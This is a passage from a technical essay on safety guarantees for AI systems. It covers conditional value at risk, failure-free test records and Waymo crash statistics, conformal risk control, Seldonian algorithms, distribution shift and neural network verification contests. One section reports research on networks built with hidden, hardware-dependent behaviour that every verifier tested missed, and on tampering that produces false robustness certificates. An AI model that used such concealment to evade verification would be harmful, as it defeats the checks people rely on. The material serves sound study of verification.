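Even a correct average of the right kind of harm can mislead. In the table, system A causes a loss of 10 with probability 0.1, system B causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001, and neither causes any other loss.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 10 | 100 |
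| Average over the worst 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

The average loss over a chosen share of worst cases is called conditional value at risk. For system B, the worst 1% consists of the 0.1% of cases that lose 1,000 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so the average is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. A limit on the average loss over all cases, which is common in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), does not distinguish A from B, and neither does conditional value at risk at the 10% level. Somebody has to make a value judgement about how rare a disaster the analysis should take into account.

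Estimating the risk of rare disasters also requires a lot of data. In 1,000 independent tests of system B, the chance of seeing no loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Anyone who relied on those loss-free results would put zero in every row of B's column.

### What a record without failures shows

Suppose that each of *n* independent trials fails with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

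(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, three times system B's true rate. The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound in at most 5% of repeated uses, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe.

The 3 becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two. This quantifies part of the epistemic uncertainty in the example of the two hospitals. The hospital that found one overdose in 1,000 doses gets an upper bound of 0.47%, while the one that found 1,000 in a million gets about 0.105%.

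*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it, would take the same fleet about 500 years and 11 billion miles.

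Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.035 per million miles, still far below the human rate of 0.23. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent than the benchmark.

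By the end of June the total had reached 271.3 million miles and was growing by about 50 million a quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. That distance meets the requirement calculated in 2016 only if there were no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

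Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of the US insurance industry, has done an independent check. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer crashes with injuries than for human drivers in the same places and years. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68%. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though the sample there was small. The institute could study only Waymo because other companies do not have to publish comparable mileage.

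Waymo's benchmark leaves out motorways, and its cities have little snow. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that the relevant comparison is with the driving its cars replace. That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but a less convincing one for someone choosing between a robotaxi ride and a new car with automatic emergency braking.

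The 3/*n* rule assumes that *p* stays the same, but software updates can change it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, the autonomous vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman (2025) called the RAND paper dated and warned that every update potentially invalidates earlier experience. If only the latest quarter's 50 million miles counted, and they included no deaths, the upper bound would still be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles is probably too strict, since many updates change little, but the rule provides no way to calculate how many to keep.

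Koopman also argues that a good overall result can hide increased risk in some places or for some groups. Waymo's breakdown is evidence against this for pedestrians and cyclists, since crashes that injured them fell by 93% and 84%, respectively. The smallest reduction among the main crash types was 48%, for injuries in rear-end collisions.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a reply on the same list, defended the RAND calculation. Ladkin saw nothing dated in it and pointed out that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years earlier. He still seems right about deaths, but the pessimism is now outdated for injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a 20% improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has passed that mileage with a much larger improvement.

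### Conformal risk control

Test miles measure the risk of a finished system, whereas conformal risk control adjusts a system to keep its average loss within a preset limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began in the late 1990s.

Suppose a hospital's language model reads a patient's notes and lists drugs that might interact dangerously with a new prescription. It scores each drug and lists those that score at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ gives a longer and more cautious list. The loss is the share of truly dangerous drugs missing from the list. The hospital proceeds as follows:

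1. It collects a calibration set of cases that the model never saw in training, and pharmacists supply the right answers. Here there are 99 cases.
2. It sets a limit α on the average loss, say 0.1.
3. For each λ, it adds up the losses over the 99 cases, adds 1 for the worst loss that the next patient could suffer, and divides by 100.
4. It chooses the smallest λ for which the result is at most 0.1.

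If the losses add up to 14.2 at λ = 0.5, 10.3 at λ = 0.6 and 8.6 at λ = 0.7, the results are 0.152, 0.113 and 0.096, so the hospital chooses 0.7. In general, with *n* calibration cases, average loss *R̂*ₙ(λ) and largest possible loss *B*, the rule is to choose the smallest λ such that

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) *R̂*ₙ(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss for the next patient is then at most α. The proof uses the smallest λ that would bring the average loss over all 100 cases, including the next patient's, down to α. If the order of the cases carries no information, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the expected loss at that λ is at most α. The hospital cannot see the next patient's case, so it assumes the largest possible loss for it and therefore chooses the same λ or a larger one. A larger λ never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

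Under mild extra conditions, the rule's expected loss is at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.08 in the example, so little of the permitted risk goes unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) identifies unused risk and presents a procedure that uses it.

The guarantee is an average over patients, so the average loss in a small group can be well above the limit. A hospital that wants to protect such a group has to calibrate a separate threshold for it, then use the more cautious of the two thresholds for everyone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when several losses each have their own limit and threshold, using the most cautious threshold keeps every loss within its limit.

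The proof also requires a loss that never rises as λ rises. Lengthening a list of drugs cannot make the list itself miss more dangers, but nurses on a busy ward may stop reading long lists, and then a more cautious setting can do more harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise with λ, the rule's expected loss may be close to the largest possible value. They address this by replacing the loss at each λ with its highest value at that λ or any larger one. On the ward, this would require knowing how nurses react to lists of every length.

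They tested the method on a system that answers questions by finding passages in Wikipedia and extracting several hundred candidate answers. The loss was 1 minus the word overlap between the best listed answer and a correct one, and the limit was 0.3. Over 1,000 random splits into 2,500 calibration questions and 1,110 test questions, the mean loss was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.0150.

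The mean agrees with the theorem, but the spread shows that many single runs must have exceeded 0.3. A hospital calibrates only once, and its run may be one of these. The model is several generations old, but this matters little for the guarantee because the method works with any model that scores its answers. The measure of loss matters more, because it penalizes a correct answer in unexpected words and would assign a low loss to a wrong answer that differs from the right one only by the word "not".

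Later work extends the method to other systems and other kinds of risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) handles losses that have no threshold to adjust by putting the adjustable parameter on the policy, so calibration changes how likely the system is to choose each action. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) uses conformal risk control to build controllers from requirements in ordinary language. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the guarantee from the average loss to conditional value at risk, which Angelopoulos and colleagues had left as an open problem. With this guarantee, a user can set a limit that system A meets and system B does not. The losses must still not increase as λ increases, and the calibration cases must still resemble the new one.

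### Seldonian algorithms

Conformal risk control bounds an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn. A hospital that has only one may prefer a guarantee that the system it gets is very probably acceptable. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a framework for this, which appeared in the journal Science as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They named the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Each has to satisfy a constraint of the form

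Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *D* is the data, *a* is the learning algorithm, and *a*(*D*) is the model or policy it returns. The function *g* measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. The user chooses *g* and δ, where δ is the maximum allowed probability that an unlucky sample leads the algorithm to return an unacceptable model or policy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that a typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to select a candidate and the other for a safety test, which calculates an upper bound on *g* that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The split is necessary because the algorithm chose the candidate because it did well on the first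 part of the data, so a test on the same data would be too favourable.

Suppose at most 5% of a system's recommendations may be harmful, and δ is 0.05. A candidate makes harmful recommendations in 2% of 1,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)), here 3.9 percentage points. The upper bound is 5.9%, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 2,000 cases and the same 2%, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points, the bound is 4.7%, and the candidate passes. Under the framework, designers also aim to maximise usefulness, to rule out algorithms that never return a solution.

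Thomas and colleagues first tested the idea by predicting students' grades from entrance exam scores, using data from 43,303 students. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts website about the research. The Seldonian algorithms were required to keep the gap in average error below 0.05 with approximately 95% probability, and they did so while always returning a solution.

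The guarantee covers only the definition of unfairness that the user enters. Someone else might want equal average predictions for men and women, which is a different constraint. In a related test on predicting whether a grade average would exceed 3.0, the team enforced five common definitions of fairness, and every competing method badly violated at least one. Some definitions conflict, and a user who enters incompatible ones should expect "No Solution Found".

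The second experiment concerned how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues defined *g* as the increase in low blood sugar compared with the patient's initial treatment policy. In a detailed simulation of human metabolism, a standard learning algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often returned policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

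By the 3/*n* rule, 200 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 1.5% for patients like those in the experiment, all of whom were simulated. The constraint only rules out making treatment worse, so a patient could stay on a dangerous initial treatment without violating the guarantee.

The 2025 paper on human feedback applies the same split to language models that learn from people's judgements of their answers. Each answer in the safety test still needs a harm score. If another model assigns the scores, the guarantee covers harm as measured by that model.

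### When the future differs from the sample

All these methods assume that future cases resemble the sample. The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials with a constant failure rate, and Seldonian algorithms typically assume that the sample comes from the same distribution as the data in use. Conformal risk control needs the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. If the data in use differ from the data behind a guarantee, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee can fail even if the calculation is correct.

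Suppose the hospital calibrates its list of drug interactions on 100 patients, 10 of them children. At the chosen λ, the average loss is 0.3 for children and 0.05 for adults. The losses add up to 7.5, and (7.5 + 1)/101 is 0.084, so the threshold meets the limit of 0.1. The hospital then lends the system, unchanged, to a clinic where half the patients are children. The average loss there is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, which is above the limit.

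If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can restore the guarantee with a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, which weights each calibration case by how common such patients are in the new setting relative to the old one. Each child gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each adult a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For a new patient who is a child, the corrected average is (17.5 + 5)/(100 + 5), or about 0.21, so the system must use a larger λ.

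Reweighting works only if the relation between features and right answers stays the same. If a new drug changes which combinations are dangerous, reweighting the old patients doesn't help. The proof also assumes that the correct weights are known. Developers can estimate them from new cases without known answers, but Angelopoulos and colleagues left estimated weights to future research. If the calibration set came from a hospital that treats no children, no weight can make up for the missing cases.

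For an arbitrary shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound based on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For each calibration case, the bound adds *B* times the distance between that case's distribution and the new case's. If the loss cannot exceed 1, so that *B* = 1, then 99 calibration cases at a distance of 0.01 each raise a limit of 0.1 to 1.09, which makes the bound useless.

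A direct argument gives a much tighter limit when all calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case is an independent draw from another. The shift can then raise the expected loss by at most *B* times the distance between the two distributions, so the limit becomes 0.11. Both arguments require knowing the distance to a population that the system has not yet encountered.

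*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) weakens the assumption further. It gives more weight to calibration cases that are more relevant to the new one, such as recent cases when conditions drift. Its bound loosens as the weighted cases differ more from the new case. This approach suits gradual change, but after a sudden change, such as a new treatment guideline, even last week's cases may be misleading.

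Fresh calibration data can restore the original guarantee once conditions settle. If pharmacists can label 25 cases a week, collecting a new set of 99 takes about four weeks, and until then the hospital uses a threshold calibrated on the old conditions. Conditions may never settle if the system itself keeps changing them, since predictions can alter the behaviour of the people they describe.

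## What is proved when a neural network is verified?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about every input in a set. Unlike a statistical guarantee, such a proof does not depend on a sample that resembles the cases met in use. It holds however often each input occurs, so distribution shift cannot invalidate it as long as the inputs stay inside the set.

### The problem

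A neural network is a formula with many numerical parameters. It passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through layers of units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has fixed the parameters, the network is an ordinary function *f*, and the claim to prove has the form

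for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies ψ

where *X* is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the claim or to find a counterexample, meaning an input in *X* whose output breaks ψ.

The usual case is local robustness. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can change a network's answer, even when a person sees no difference. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines *X* as the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input *x\**, and ψ as the requirement that the network give them all the same label as *x\**. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score, so ψ holds if the original label's score never falls below any other. For example, if distance is measured as the largest change to any single value and ε is 1/255, each value in a digital photograph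 may go up or down by at most one of its 255 brightness steps.

Some properties come from the task instead. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its experimental neural version consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, scores five possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and recommends the one with the lowest score. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a whole region of encounters, and its relevance to safety is clear.

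### Why verification is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that made ACAS Xu the field's standard test. Their verifier extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in their report on an annual contest between verifiers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished.

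Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. For example, a single neuron can evaluate the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for 50 clauses gives 50 only if all of them are true. A few more neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output ever reaches 50 could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

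One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 networks built this way from puzzles with known answers and up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical instances are much easier.

### Bounds and branches

A small network shows how current verifiers work. It has two inputs between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
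*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose ψ is *y* ≥ −0.5. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks the range of each quantity. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₁. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. This gives *y* a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which is too low to prove ψ. The bound is correct but loose, because it combines *h*₁ = 0 with *h*₂ = 1. These values never occur together, since *h*₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then *h*₂ is 0 too.

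Linear bound propagation keeps some of this connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, *h*₁ is exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2. This gives

*y* ≥ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

which is just enough for ψ. It would not be enough to prove *y* ≥ 0, and for that the verifier has to split the problem on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂:

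- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₂ = 0, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so *y* ≥ 0 always holds. No better bound exists, because *y* is 0 when both inputs are 0.

Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier computes a bound for the whole of *X*. If the bound does not prove ψ, the verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing the sign of one neuron's sum, and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again, usually searching for counterexamples as well. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Tight bounds help the verifier prove a part early, so it doesn't have to check the cases inside that part separately.

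A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. The α refers to the lines that bound a neuron from below. When the neuron's sign is undecided, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the tool adjusts the slopes to get the best final bound. The β refers to weights on the conditions that each split adds, such as *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂. Much of the tool's speed comes from using a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound many parts at once.

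A verifier is sound if whatever it declares proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim. Branch and bound can be sound and complete for ReLU networks, because fixing the sign of every neuron's input leaves only linear formulas. No verifier can be both for programs in general. With a time limit, even a complete verifier often returns "unknown".

### Certificates from sensitivity and from noise

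*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a quicker method, which measures how sensitive the network is. The margin is the gap between the winning label's score and another label's, and the Lipschitz constant *L* is an upper limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin over every other label exceeds *L*ε, no input within ε can change the answer. With a margin of 2 and *L* = 5, the check succeeds for ε = 0.3, because 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. It fails for ε = 0.5, although the network may still be robust there, since *L* must hold even for the most sensitive inputs anywhere. The check takes milliseconds, and Murray notes that researchers have recently applied it to models with billions of parameters.

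Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's inner workings at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They replace the network *f* with a smoothed classifier *g*. To label an input, *g* adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every value, runs *f* on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. If *f* gives that label with probability at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then *g* keeps the label for every input closer than

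*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. The distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one.

The formula follows from the worst case. Moving the input by a distance *r* moves all the noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. The label loses the most probability when a flat boundary separates the copies that receive it from those that do not, and the copies move straight towards that boundary. The label's probability then drops from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*.

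Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,200 of 10,000 copies get the same label. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.001 subtracts a margin of 1.9 percentage points, which leaves *p* ≥ 0.901. Since Φ⁻¹(0.901) is about 1.29, *R* is about 0.64. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them shifts each value by about three brightness steps.

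The certificate holds only with high probability because the sample may make the network look more robust than it is. With δ = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images this way could produce up to ten false certificates on average. More samples allow a smaller δ, but each prediction already takes thousands of runs of *f*. The certificate applies only to *g*, so it does not protect a user who runs *f* directly to save time.

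### What current verifiers can prove

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Seven tools competed in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

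α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 contest it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Of these, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. The table gives the share of problems that the three highest-placed tools solved on four benchmarks, from the results of Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input values | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
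|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy for verification tools. Tools had 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. A solved problem can show that a network is unsafe. In 47 of the 186 problems, all three tools found a counterexample, an encounter in which a network gives advice that the property forbids. The contest also had 50 new ACAS Xu problems about monotonicity, the requirement that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Monotonicity is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs of the same network. It was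 false in all 50 problems.

Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. It gave no wrong answers, whereas some older tools gave many, such as NeuralSAT with 94 and nnenum with 58, counting missing counterexamples. This is a good result, but the contest can only partly check it. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, while a claimed proof usually counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. For example, SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples and declares a property proved if the estimate satisfies it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet the tool got full marks on two benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

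Vision transformers use the same type of network as today's language models. Their attention mechanism multiplies computed values together, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 (61.5%) for α,β-CROWN. The lower figure is the safer estimate of what tools can prove here, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems, and finished tenth overall. The benchmark's designers had also removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

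These transformers are also small, with two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation than standard transformers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each value to change by up to 1/255. The designers left out problems that a basic method could already solve, so the percentages measure performance on hard cases, not the share of all images that the tools could certify.

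VGG-16, an image classifier, is almost 2,000 times larger, and α,β-CROWN proved every property tested, but there were only 18. Each property covered changes to one image, and some let only a single pixel vary. Other large networks in the contest have few inputs. Some have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and an image generator with up to 68 million parameters has five inputs, each confined to a small range. In another benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

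Language models are much larger. Qwen3-32B, one of the models used to test Agent-C, has 32 billion parameters, about 230 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the vision transformers, and it is far from the largest. The results for VGG-16 and the quick Lipschitz check suggest that size is not the only obstacle. A proof about a language model would also need a useful ψ, and few of the things people want from its answers can be written as a formula.

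Training can make a network's robustness easier to prove, but it can also make the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. A network trained for a stronger guarantee, against changes of 8/255, was much less accurate. It labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35.5%.

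### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about networks use real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. In the small network above, *y* is positive whenever *x*₂ is positive, because the expressions for *y* in the two cases, 2*x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, are then both positive. But if *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.000000001, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ both round to 1 in common 32-bit arithmetic. The computer therefore returns *y* = 0, which violates the property even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

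The order of operations also affects the result. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 in 64-bit arithmetic, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library or how many inputs they process together. The same network can therefore compute slightly different functions on different machines.

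Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. They modified a digit classifier by adding neurons that compute sums like these and so detect where the network is running. The modified network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in one setting and only 0.11% in another. For one version, changing the batch size between one and ten images on the same type of graphics processor was enough to switch between the two results. They gave five such networks to eight verifiers. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the network that detects numerical precision and in the hardest network that detects the order of addition, although none of the eight computing environments in the tests triggered the behaviour in the second. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still analyse a different function from the one in use.

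For networks that nobody has tampered with, the gap seems much less important. Murray used three ordinary image classifiers to test a certifier that itself works in exact arithmetic. At the usual values of ε, a search found no certified test image with a counterexample. False certificates existed only for other inputs and for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then added very large constants inside the digit classifier and subtracted their effect at the end. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had counterexamples. After the corresponding change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The danger is therefore greatest for an organisation that downloads a network from someone it does not trust.

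The 2026 competition changed its rules because of the same problem. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that lay outside *X* by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property on *X* while another found a violation there, just past the boundary, and both answers would count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within *X*, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use that result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that this is a compromise, since their reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic.

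Murray's proposed repair keeps the Lipschitz constant for the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores at any input within ε. The margin must then cover both. On most of the networks tested, the certifier lost few certificates as a result. The method assumes standard rounding rules and covers only networks built from simple layers and functions such as ReLU, which excludes transformers. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has confirmed the theory from a short list of axioms, but the certifier itself is unverified software.

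Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC, in its basic setup, solved 162 without a mistake and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but raised 121 false alarms. So far, these tools model the computation more faithfully but can handle far fewer verification problems.

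Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the machine. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding are all fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same steps and its bounds will hold. PyRAT's developers have similarly qualified their claim of floating-point soundness. They made the claim in 2025, when the tool competed on CPUs, and limited it to CPUs in 2026, when the tool competed on a GPU.

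### What the property leaves out

Even a proof about the exact program establishes only ψ, and only for inputs in *X*. In local robustness, *X* is a ball around one input. The ball stands in for the inputs a person would treat as the same, and it is used because distance is easy to write as a formula. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel or brightened by two steps may look the same to a viewer, but it usually lies outside a ball of radius 1/255 around the original.

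Each proof covers only the ball around one image, so a photograph taken tomorrow will almost certainly lie outside every ball verified today. The 66% of test images with a proof of robustness is a statistical estimate of how often a new image would get one, and it is reliable only if new images resemble the test set. ψ compares the network's answers only with each other, so a scanner that always reports "no tumour" satisfies ψ. Researchers can avoid this by counting only images that the network labels correctly, but then people have to supply the right labels.

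Several benchmarks replace the ball with a set of inputs closer to real use. The indoor robot benchmark uses the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. Even for these tiny movements, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 6 of the 100 problems. The camera might never produce those images, because the property lets every pixel vary independently within its range. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. All 72 of its problems are solved, but the proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate.

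The benchmark closest to language models, safeNLP, covers two things a chatbot might have to recognise: a user asking whether it is human, and a risky medical query. Each sentence was reworded in ways meant to preserve its meaning. A language model turned every version into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30, and *X* is the smallest box that contains them all. The task is to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the right label. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems, but in 662 of them the answer was a counterexample, a point in the box that gets the wrong label. Some of these points may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of can fall outside the box. The language model is outside the system boundary, so a change to it could make every proof irrelevant.

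The ACAS Xu properties avoid most of these problems because they are based on the purpose of the advice. But each property concerns only one piece of advice at one moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on how they move in response and on the advice that follows, and none of the ten properties includes an equation for how an aircraft turns.

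## How can a system that acts on the world be kept in safe states?

To prove that two aircraft stay apart, an analyst has to describe how their actions change the state of the world. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe this with probabilities and limit the expected harm. Control engineers usually write equations of motion and look for a set of states that the system never has to leave.

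### A limit on expected cost

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, such as one delivery by a hospital robot.

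Eitan Altman gave the constrained version its standard treatment in 1999. It adds a cost *c* and a limit *d*:

maximise E[Σ *r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] subject to E[Σ *c*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *d*

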